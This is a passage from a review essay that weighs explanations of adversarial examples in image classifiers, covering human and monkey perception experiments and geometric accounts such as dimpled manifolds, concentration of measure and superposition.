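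Li and colleagues' transfer results are a more serious limit on the feature account. With changes of up to 4/255 on CIFAR-10, adversarial examples transferred well among three network designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. If non-robust features were so prominent in photographs that any network would learn them, the examples should have transferred well in both cases. Engstrom and colleagues had already suggested in 2019 that perhaps only certain architectures can learn these features, but Li and colleagues found that the training method mattered much more than the architecture. The feature account therefore explains transfer best among networks that learn from class labels.

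## Do people respond to the same perturbations?

If networks rely on real patterns that people don't use, a perturbation that makes a network label a cat "dog" should have little or no effect on how people judge the picture. Testing this requires showing people the altered pictures, since the relabelling experiments involved only networks. If people leaned even very slightly towards "dog", that would also count against the data explanation, because a random gap in a network's training has nothing to do with dogs.

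Most of these experiments test whether perturbations designed against networks transfer to people, because researchers can compute a network's gradient but not a person's. If a perturbation doesn't transfer, people may still have weaknesses of their own that nobody knows how to find.

### What "imperceptible" can mean

A change may be called imperceptible because people don't notice it, because they still give the picture the same name, or because it has no effect at all on their judgement. A change can meet one of these criteria but not another. For example, people may easily see a faint grain over a photograph of a cat and still call the animal a cat. A change that nobody would mention might still influence a choice between two nearly identical pictures.

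*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes a survey in which 330 people judged whether pictures contained a perturbation, with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 8/255. The instructions included an example at 1/255 to warn participants that the difference could be hard to see.

Other researchers use a formula to judge whether people can see a change. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* counts changes of up to 2/255 as imperceptible, partly because their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, is above 40 decibels. A ratio of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by the usual limit of eight steps gives a ratio of only 30 decibels, so by this standard people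 could see the change.

### A glimpse of 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that the definition of an adversarial example should not require the change to be imperceptible. If it did, nobody could make one for people, because changing what a person thinks a picture shows also changes what the person perceives. They count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture.

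The 38 participants chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each ImageNet picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupted visual processing. People make some errors on unaltered pictures under these conditions, which makes a small additional effect easier to measure. The brain also has little time to use its many feedback connections, which the attacked networks lack.

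Elsayed and colleagues designed each perturbation to fool ten convolutional networks at once, and added a layer that imitates how the eye blurs anything away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 brightness steps, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. People could see these changes, but would generally still have named the right class if given unlimited time.

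As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The inverted perturbation was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture, and it changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures. People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who include several of the same researchers, reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

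The upright perturbation might have caused errors by covering up a useful detail, such as the shape of an ear. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which both answers were wrong. For instance, they might perturb a picture of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. The perturbation limit was 40 brightness steps. For all three pairs of classes, people chose the targeted class significantly more than half the time. Covering up details can't easily explain this, because the pictures showed neither of the classes people could choose. The preference was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

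The effect did not require a time limit. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test with cats and dogs and let 50 people look for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They accept that covered details could explain some of the original difference in errors.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. In seven, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked participants to guess those answers. In the other, they asked what the pictures showed. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network labels "bagel" or "pinwheel" with high confidence. The rest were handwritten digits with some altered pixels, photographs with a patch of noise in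 one corner, and computer-rendered objects with misleading surfaces. All the patterns and alterations were visible.

Depending on the experiment, between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that this way of counting makes weak agreement look strong. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches to count as agreeing, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. By that rule, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues instead calculated the average share of pictures on which people and the machine gave the same answer.

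| Pictures and task | Number of options | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, guess the machine's label | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
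| Altered digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects with misleading surfaces | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement is above chance in every row, but five new experiments by Dujmović and colleagues suggest that much of it comes from ruling out labels that obviously don't fit. When people chose between the network's label and three random ones for ten fooling images, average agreement was 49.8%, against 25% for guessing. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the random labels were replaced with ones that fitted the visible pattern equally well, such as "lighter" and "table lamp" for a fluorescent orange curve that the network labels "volcano". On new static-like patterns that the researchers generated, average agreement was no better than chance, and it was not significantly better for any single pattern.

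Even when networks agreed on an image's label, people did not tend to choose it. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 images that ten networks labelled confidently and almost unanimously. When people chose between the networks' label and well-matched alternatives, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by chance.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people distinguish between looking like a thing and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a network has to pick a label from its list. That may explain why the networks' answers seem so strange, but not why people drop the network's label as soon as another label fits the same orange curve.

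None of this is much evidence about faint perturbations. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in a well-known photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon", since such changes are often too small for a monitor to display. They attribute people's failure to see these changes to the limits of eyesight rather than to how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail when a picture's colours or an object's pose change, which people can easily see. Limited eyesight doesn't seem to explain every difference between people and networks, but it must matter when a perturbation is no larger than one brightness step, or lies outside the narrow band of spatial frequencies that people use to recognise objects.

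### Which omelette looks more like a cat?

The best evidence on small perturbations comes from a task that participants can't answer from the visible content of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues showed them two altered versions of the same picture side by side, with no time limit, and asked which looked more like some class. For example, they might show two versions of a picture of an omelette and ask which looks more like a cat. Someone completely unaffected by the perturbations would choose the network's answer half the time.

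They ran three versions of this test, each with almost 400 people and with limits of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. In the first, both pictures showed a cat, one perturbed to seem more like a cat to the networks and the other less. In the second, one picture was perturbed towards a wrong class and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. In the third, the two pictures were perturbed towards different wrong classes, such as cat and truck, and the question alternated between those two classes.

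People chose the networks' answer more than half the time in all three tests. With the four limits combined, they chose it 53 to 55% of the time in the test with real cats and 55 to 57% of the time in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation and appeared for every class tested.

The last version is the most convincing, because a general preference for sharp or noisy pictures can't explain why people chose one omelette when asked about cats and the other when asked about trucks. In the test with real cats, people might have picked the sharper picture. With mirrored perturbations, they might have picked the more distorted one, although a further control suggested that they didn't.

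The effect on people was very small. When perturbations were limited to two brightness steps, half the usual ImageNet limit, people in this last test chose the targeted class 52% of the time. A network not used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If people and the network each followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, people followed it on about 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

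When people classified single pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. So a perturbation can affect people's judgement of a picture without changing the name they give it.

Unlike in ordinary attacks, each perturbation had to fool six networks at once and keep working when the picture was rotated, resized or shifted, to allow for people sitting at different angles and distances from their screens. Both requirements probably favour patterns that many networks use over the quirks of any one network.

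The type of network also made a difference. Veerabadran and colleagues made perturbations of up to 16 steps against either two convolutional networks or two vision transformers, and asked 396 people which picture looked more like the target class. People picked the one made against transformers about 61% of the time. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer them more when the difference in edges was larger, though the correlation was weak (0.16). The transformers also had a slightly higher shape bias than the convolutional networks (46.9% compared with 41.7%). This is modest evidence that shape is part of what people and networks share.

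### What people recognise in the perturbations themselves

A perturbation can also contain something recognisable that is hidden by noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to remove the noise by averaging. They attacked 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes through 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of each photograph per network, and averaged the 2,700 perturbations for each photograph.

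Averaging the perturbations keeps what they have in common and shrinks random differences. If the noise were independent between networks but identical across the ten copies, it would shrink by a factor of √270, or about 16. If it were independent in all 2,700 perturbations, it would shrink by a factor of about 52. Averaging also combines partial features, since one network may respond to a shark's fin and another to its tail.

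The perturbations of a shark photograph showed the outline of a shark when the attack aimed only to make the networks wrong, not to produce a particular wrong class. Menn and colleagues showed averaged perturbations, without the photographs and with the contrast raised, to four groups of twelve people and asked them to name the class. They excluded the highest and lowest score in each group, and the remaining scores averaged 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. They did not test people on perturbations from a single network, but they did test a separate network, VGG-16, which classified 56% of the averaged perturbations correctly and did no better than chance on the single-network ones.

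People recognised the *original* class. The averaged perturbation is roughly a negative of the object, so adding it to the photograph reduces the contrast of the features that identify the shark. Menn and colleagues call this masking. With every value changed by 0.02, or about five brightness steps, the averaged perturbation lowered the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, compared with 63.3% for perturbations made against one network. Changing only the area of the object lowered accuracy to about 37%, while changing only the background, which was larger, left it above 60%.

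The evidence for recognisable features of the *target* class is much weaker. Averaged perturbations from a Siamese cat towards "tiger" added orange fur and stripes, and those from a hen towards "cock" enlarged and reddened the comb. The researchers picked these examples and did not test viewers, and the classes in each pair are alike. For a pair such as car and snake, different networks produced different features, which tended to cancel out when averaged.

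Menn and colleagues show that many networks, when attacked, share a sensitivity to the parts of an object that people also use. They suggest that hidden features of this kind partly explain why networks could learn from the relabelled pictures of Ilyas and colleagues, but their own results make that doubtful. The relabelling experiment used perturbations from a single network, mostly between unlike classes, and depended on features of the target class. Averaging revealed least under those conditions.

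### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

People respond far more strongly when the attack targets an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, perturbed photographs using four versions of ResNet-50, one with standard training and three trained against attacks of different strengths. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine classes, including dog, bird and crab.

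Gaziv and colleagues used L2 budgets of up to 30. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a budget of 30 changes each color value by about 20 brightness steps, roughly five times the usual ImageNet limit. They chose this maximum because random changes of that size don't affect which class people see.

Perturbations made with the standard network had very little effect on people, even at a budget of 30. When the perturbations were made with a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When a perturbation was designed to produce a particular wrong class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no such effect. The results were similar whether people saw the picture for 100 or 800 milliseconds.

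So people, like networks, can classify a picture the same way after random changes of a given size, yet classify it differently after a chosen change of that size. But these perturbations are perceptible, and it isn't clear that they fooled anybody. If most people see a dog in the altered picture, one could equally say that it is now a picture of a dog. The same doubt arose when three members of Bartoldson's team misread many attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and there too the attacked network had undergone adversarial training.

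The comparison between networks is more informative than the 90% figure because the budget and photographs were the same, and only the network guiding the attack differed. Fooling an adversarially trained network takes a more substantial change, which people evidently recognise. We would expect this if standard networks use both features that people share and many others that hardly affect people. But people typically needed a perturbation about twice as strong to be affected as much as a second adversarially trained network.

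*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) uses networks to try to steer people's answers. It generates pictures that lie on a network's border between two classes, such as bird and monkey, or frog and turtle. Further training on a group's answers made the network about 4% better at predicting that group, and training on one person's answers added about 2%. The researchers then used the retrained networks to make pictures intended to push particular people towards one answer. These pictures are visibly ambiguous, so they are better evidence of how people differ than of how they respond to faint perturbations.

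### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, found a way to attack a visual system more directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that recognises objects. This area is loosely comparable to a network's last layer before the class scores.

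They began with an adversarially trained network and fitted it to predict how each site would respond to pictures. Over six days, they repeatedly attacked this model, showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures for 100 milliseconds each, and used the recordings to improve it. For perturbations with an L2 length of 1, the smallest they tested, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the last.

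Guo and colleagues compared neurons with network units by dividing each change in response by how much that site's or unit's response normally varies from picture to picture. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity could only be higher than measured, because the attack on them relied on an imperfect model of the neurons, while the attacks on the networks used their actual weights.

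On average, a perturbation of length 4 made a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. At length 10, which is about seven brightness steps per value, the sites fired 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their preferred class. Most of the altered pictures looked nothing like the preferred class.

This complicates the argument, which Prach and Lampert and others rely on, that human vision proves a classifier can be both robust and accurate. But Guo and colleagues measured responses in the monkey's cortex, not the monkey's choices. The neurons they recorded are one stage of a larger system, and a perturbation tuned to one site need not change what the animal sees. The brain may combine signals from many sites in a way that cancels such disturbances.

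Research on human brains supports the same conclusion, though less directly. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used brain scans of people looking at photographs to build network models of the areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Most of its perturbations were too small for people in a pilot experiment to detect. The perturbations shifted responses in brain-like ways in models built on adversarially trained networks, but not in models built on standard ones. The effect of such perturbations on the brain areas themselves is still unknown.

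### Pictures that are the same only to a network

Researchers can also reverse the test by looking for a large change that affects people's responses but not the network's. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, and many of these were unrecognisable to people. The images that Ilyas and colleagues matched to a standard network were similar to metamers, since the network responded to each one much as it did to a quite different photograph.

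According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, people find metamers easier to recognise when they come from robust networks. The paper also cites evidence that robust networks still make different errors than people do. Adversarial training therefore seems to make a network's vision more like human vision, but not the same.

The reverse test isn't entirely independent of the ordinary one. If faint changes can push a network's responses almost anywhere, a program searching for a metamer can reach the required responses by adding faint patterns, without making the picture recognisable. Unrecognisable metamers may then be another result of this sensitivity to faint changes, which would explain why adversarial training helps with both.

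### A weak shared sensitivity, or a product of the test?

These experiments could mean that people share some of the sensitivity that makes standard networks easy to fool, but much more weakly. They could also mean that the overlap appears only when researchers use larger perturbations, adversarially trained networks or forced choices.

The side-by-side tests by Veerabadran and colleagues are evidence against much of the second reading. They showed an effect at two brightness steps, with unlimited viewing and without any adversarially trained network. People did have to choose between two pictures, but a forced choice can't by itself create a preference for the target. If the perturbation carried nothing that people respond to, they would choose the target half the time. The forced choice only makes a weak influence measurable.

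The objection about the networks is stronger. When Gaziv and colleagues used a single standard network, people showed no lean towards the target class even at a budget of 30. Their nine-way choice was a much less sensitive test because the perturbation had to overcome the visible object, so the two results don't conflict. In another side-by-side test, Veerabadran and colleagues used just two convolutional networks, and people still chose the target 51.5% of the time. An attack on one standard network probably contains a small component that affects people and a much larger one that affects only networks, but none of these studies measured the proportions.

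The first reading therefore fits better, as long as it doesn't mean that people respond weakly to everything in the perturbation. Chance gaps in a network's training would not make people lean towards the target class, so these perturbations can't exploit only such gaps. The claim that networks use features people are not sensitive to is also too strong, because people are sensitive to some of those features, though much less than networks are.

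Researchers have not settled why people respond so weakly. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback connections in the brain may correct the errors when people have enough time. Veerabadran and colleagues add that people learn from much richer experience than labelled photographs, use vision for many tasks besides naming things, and perceive scenes as separate objects in three dimensions. But part of the difference may come from the attacks. Every perturbation in the human experiments was designed against a network. The only team that could keep correcting its model of the neurons it was attacking more than doubled the effect within days.

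## Could the cause lie in the network and in high-dimensional space instead?

A small, well-chosen change to the input can usually flip the answer of a neural network with random weights. This network hasn't been trained, so its errors can't come from scarce training data, reliance on texture, or hidden patterns learned from photographs. Some researchers therefore look for the cause in how networks compute or in the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. A few of their accounts compete with the three main explanations, but others describe the same facts in geometric terms.

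### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to linearity. If a network behaves much like a weighted sum of pixel values, tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the score, whatever the network has learned.

Linearity lets small changes add up, but the score of the unaltered image also adds up over thousands of inputs. The weights determine whether the changes add up to enough to alter the classification. In the worked example based on Schmidt and colleagues' model, both classifiers were exact weighted sums, but only the one trained on a single example was easy to fool. Adding pixels doesn't automatically help the attacker. Copying every pixel into a two-by-two block and giving each copy the original weight quadruples the attacker's largest shift, but it also quadruples the score of the unaltered image.

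Comparing attacks can test the hypothesis that networks are nearly linear. If a network were exactly linear around an image, a single step along the signs of the gradient would be the best possible attack under an L-infinity limit, and PGD would gain nothing by recomputing the gradient. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, object that PGD does work better, so networks must curve noticeably even over short distances. Still, one step fools most ordinary networks often enough that they can't be far from linear. Linearity is probably a better explanation of why attacks are so easy to compute than of why they exist. It is also compatible with the main explanations, since a nearly linear network could be vulnerable because too little data gave it bad weights, or because it relies on faint patterns that do predict the class.

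### A boundary that tilts

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of images that a classifier scores equally for both. According to Salvatore and colleagues, Tanay and Griffin argued in 2016 that linearity is not enough to explain why imperceptible changes fool classifiers. They proposed that the boundary tilts so that it passes close to the images in directions along which they hardly vary.

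Suppose, for example, that each image is just two numbers. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second is almost always zero. If a classifier uses only the first number as its score, its boundary is at a distance of 1 from every image. If training adds 20 times the second number to the score, the answers barely change, because the added term is almost always zero. But changing the second number by 0.05 can now cancel the first number's contribution, so the boundary is only about 0.05 away. Accuracy on ordinary images is the same, so standard training doesn't penalize the tilt in the boundary.

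The example doesn't show why the classifier gave weight to the second number. This may have been an accident of the random starting weights or of a small sample, in which case more data might correct it. Or the second number may differ very slightly between the classes, which would make it a non-robust feature. Goh's formula expresses the same idea, since an attack weakens a feature most where photographs vary least. On CIFAR-10, such faint directions predict the class well, so training can reduce errors by tilting the boundary towards them. Boundary tilting describes the shape of the problem, but its cause still needs another explanation.

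### A boundary with dimples

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel start from the common view that natural photographs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. They compare this surface, the image manifold, to a horizontal sheet floating in a room, with red and blue patches for two classes. In their model, the network's boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet, dipping just below the red patches and rising just above the blue ones, rather than separating them with vertical walls. An attacker can therefore change how a red image is classified by moving it a short distance down across the boundary, without making the much longer sideways move to a blue patch.

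They divide training into two phases. In the first, the boundary starts wherever the random weights put it. Where it passes above the sheet, training pushes it down at red images on the wrong side, and where it passes below, training pushes it up at blue ones. After many such pushes, the boundary lies close to the sheet. In the second phase, training makes shallow dimples in the boundary around the images. Making the score change steeply in the vertical direction lets shallow dimples separate the images as well as deep ones would, but it also brings the boundary close to the images.

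Shamir and colleagues saw this behavior in small networks with two or three inputs, trained on artificial data. Nobody can draw the boundary for photographs, so they measured its average distance from CIFAR-10 test images as a ResNet-50 trained. The distance fell quickly during the first few passes through the training data, then fluctuated without falling further. But it was already small before training, so clinging can't explain all of the closeness.

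For a more direct test, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the picture from them. For CIFAR-10 they used 128 numbers, which gave 128 directions along the surface at each image. They then compared ordinary PGD with a version restricted to those directions and an attack that avoided them. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD needed changes with an average L2 length of 0.3, the restricted version needed 1.87, and the attack that avoided the surface directions needed 0.305.

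A sixfold difference is weaker support than it sounds, because an attacker with access to fewer directions always needs a longer perturbation. If a classifier were equally sensitive in every direction on average, restricting the attack to *k* of *n* directions would lengthen the perturbation by a factor of about √(*n*/*k*).

| | Directions along the surface | Expected factor if sensitivity is even | Measured factor |
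|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.9 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.5 | 5.7 |

Only CIFAR-10 shows a stronger tendency to leave the surface than equal sensitivity in every direction would produce. The angles between the perturbations and the surface follow the same pattern. So these measurements are good evidence that networks are sensitive to more than the ways photographs naturally vary, but weak evidence that training shifts their sensitivity toward other changes. The approximation of the surface is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 picture and its reconstruction, many times the length of a perturbation.

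The restricted perturbations were often easier to interpret. In one case, the attack turned the grass beside a plane blue so that the classifier would label the plane a ship. Shamir and colleagues link directions along the surface with robust features and directions away from it with non-robust ones, and they call the two accounts complementary.

### Does the relabelling experiment need hidden signals?

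The dimpled-manifold model offers a competing explanation of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose the original network's boundary passes a small distance *ε* below every cat and *ε* above every picture of guacamole. An attack moves the cats down by 2*ε* and the guacamole up by 2*ε*, and the researchers swap the labels. A new network trained on these pictures first fits its boundary to the shifted surface, then bends it back by *ε* to get the new labels right. Its boundary ends up roughly where the original one was, so it classifies ordinary cats as cats. Under this explanation, the perturbations need not resemble anything in photographs of guacamole.

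This is possible in principle, though Shamir and colleagues support it with a sketch rather than a measurement. The sketch works only if the new network uses the same "up" and "down" as the old one, despite starting from different random weights. Hidden class signals would explain why the directions match. Without them, the match needs another explanation, and Shamir and colleagues name transfer between networks as their main open problem. Prach and Lampert's experiment with deleted components also showed that photographs contain faint class signals even when nobody has attacked them.

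The two accounts differ most over adversarial training. In the dimpled-manifold model, it mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the overall boundary much the same. In the feature account, it makes the network learn to use different features. The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues favours the feature account. A new network given standard training became partly robust when its training images had been matched to a robust network, but not when they had been matched to a standard one. If the robust and standard networks differed only in the depth of their dimples, it is hard to see why the two sets of images should produce such different results.

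Shamir and colleagues also expect training on random noise to deepen the dimples, because most directions lead away from the surface. But when Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers this way, they gained almost no protection, because random noise moves an image only slightly in the direction an attacker would choose.

### Why errors are never far away

In high-dimensional spaces, most points can lie close to any region of reasonable size. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. For example, if we draw each coordinate of points in 3,072 dimensions from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, a typical point is about 55 from the centre. Yet at least half of all the points are within 2.33 of any region that contains 1% of them, however oddly shaped that region is.

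The figure comes from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies to classifiers. Among all regions containing the same share of the points, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest points within any given distance of it. A half-space containing 1% of the points begins 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, so half of all points are in it or within that distance of it. For any other region containing 1% of the points, the share is at least half.

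This connects random noise to deliberate attacks. Suppose one adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every value of a photograph, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Half the copies are within 0.233 of an error, which is less than half the usual L2 budget for CIFAR-10. For a typical copy to be more than 0.5 from an error, the classifier would have to misclassify no more than about one copy in 3.5 million. A classifier can therefore classify nearly all noisy copies correctly and still be easy to attack.

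The inequality shows how close errors must be if a classifier makes any, but it doesn't explain why the classifier makes them. A small training set or a faint misleading feature could cause the errors, and concentration of measure would then place them near most images.

### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, go further and prove a limit that applies even to a perfect classifier. They treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. If a classifier assigns a class to less than half of the cube, a random image of that class is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within L2 distance *ε*, with probability at least

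$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

*U* is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. A class spread evenly over the cube has *U* = 1, and the probability is then above 99% at a distance of 1. For comparison, two random points in the cube for CIFAR-10 are typically about 22.6 apart.

Shafahi and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on *U* not being too large, but for photographs it is likely to be enormous. If the pictures of one class filled only half the range of each of the 3,072 values, *U* would be at least 2<sup>3,072</sup>. The formula would then guarantee nothing at distances below about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random images. Under an L-infinity limit, the bound for the cube stops guaranteeing anything in high dimensions, whatever the value of *U*.

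Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested the theorem's assumption on real images. They shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space, contrary to the assumption. They also cite a proof by Pal and colleagues that strong confinement of this kind is necessary, but not sufficient, for a robust classifier to exist.

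Yet attacks became easier at higher resolution. They consistently needed less distortion to reach a given success rate across a range of networks, including some designed for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong class took only a little more distortion than causing any error, and the difference shrank as resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this comes from how geometry and image data interact or from the design of the networks. A high-resolution photograph also contains more fine detail, so their result doesn't rule out faint features as the cause.

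Human vision is the usual argument against inevitability. The theorem covers every classifier, including a person who names the class of a picture. If it applied to photographs at the usual perturbation budgets, people would also misread slightly altered pictures, but the perturbations tested so far have hardly affected them. This is strong evidence but not proof, since nobody can compute the worst perturbations for a person. Certified networks provide proof for smaller perturbations. For most CIFAR-10 test photographs, Prach and Lampert's best network provably has no adversarial example within an L2 distance of 0.14, so high-dimensional space doesn't make errors unavoidable for them at that distance.

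### Networks that have learned nothing

The theorems on random networks need no assumptions about how photographs are distributed. They fix one input and draw the network's weights at random, as developers do before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that for most such networks, a relatively small change to the input flips the answer, though the proof doesn't give a way to find that change. When the nonlinear step treats positive and negative inputs symmetrically, only the first layer has to be convolutional and random, and any number of layers of any width can follow it. For networks that set negative numbers to zero, the proof covers any fixed number of random convolutional layers.

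*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* shows that, with probability at least 95%, a single gradient step flips the sign of the score, and in a two-class network that sign determines the answer. The length of the step doesn't grow with the size of the image. For typical images, the change is therefore smaller than the image by a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs, which makes it essentially the smallest change possible.

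Three facts about random networks give the main idea. The score for a given image is probably no larger than some constant *a*, positive or negative. The gradient at that image has a length of at least another constant, *C*. And within a distance of 2*a*/*C*, the gradient changes by no more than *C*/3, so its length stays above 2*C*/3. Following the gradient downhill for 2*a*/*C* therefore lowers the score by at least

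$$\frac{2a}{C} \times \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3}$$

This is more than *a*, so a positive score becomes negative. The nearly constant gradient is a form of the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues assumed for trained networks, but here it is proved for a random network.

The theorem covers only networks with a fixed number of layers, whose width doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires a smooth nonlinear step, which excludes the common practice of setting negative numbers to zero. Both papers' main results on convolutional networks also require many numbers at each position in the image, whereas a colour photograph has only three.

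Training matters more than any of these conditions. A random network doesn't recognise anything, so flipping its answer only replaces one arbitrary answer with another. Training could move the boundary away from the photographs, but standard training rewards only correct answers on unaltered images. In Shamir and colleagues' measurements, the boundary started close to the test images and stayed close. Daniely also cites proofs by others that adversarial examples exist in trained two-layer networks. It seems likely that networks start out fragile and that standard training does little to change that.

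The network and high-dimensional space could explain some perturbations, but not all of them. Two networks with independent random weights have gradients that point in nearly unrelated directions, so a perturbation made for one should hardly affect the other. Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the attacked network but hardly ever a new one. Ordinary perturbations often fool other networks too, and a new network can learn real classes from them. Random weights alone can't produce either result, because they contain no information about cats or dogs.

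### Features that share neurons

Superposition could make even a well-trained network vulnerable to perturbations that contain no real evidence of the target class. A layer with 512 neurons can fit only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more nearly perpendicular ones. A network can therefore represent thousands of features as overlapping directions, with each neuron contributing to many of them. This overlap causes interference, where the presence of one feature slightly raises or lowers the readings of others.

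Two random directions in the activation space of 512 neurons typically overlap by about 0.035. Suppose a clear picture of a dog gives a "dog" reading of 1. An attacker activates 1,000 features unrelated to dogs, each by only 0.02, and chooses the sign of each change so that the interference raises the "dog" reading. The total increase is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.035 = 0.7. An ordinary photograph presumably contains far fewer features at once, and they aren't chosen to raise the "dog" reading, so their interference mostly cancels.

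The arithmetic shows only that superposition could be enough. A good test would vary how many features a network packs into the same neurons, keep the training images the same, and measure robustness. If superposition is a major cause, it conflicts with the third explanation, because a perturbation toward "dog" would contain small parts of many features but nothing specific to dogs. Like random weights, superposition would also have difficulty explaining why perturbations transfer between networks, unless separately trained networks arrange their features in similar ways. Superposition is therefore a natural candidate to explain Nakkiran's perturbations, but a weaker one for perturbations from which a new network can learn.

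### How many images does a network call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric account that covers many kinds of trained networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample an image from it, they start with random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9.

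They then estimate how many dimensions the samples fill. The participation ratio uses the variances *λ* of the samples along perpendicular directions:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction dominates, the ratio is close to 1. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. This estimate is too low in high dimensions when samples are limited, so it serves as a lower bound.

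| | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network (of 3,072) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | about 150 |
| LSUN photographs of one kind of scene | about 20 | about 45 |
| CLIP (of 150,528) | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

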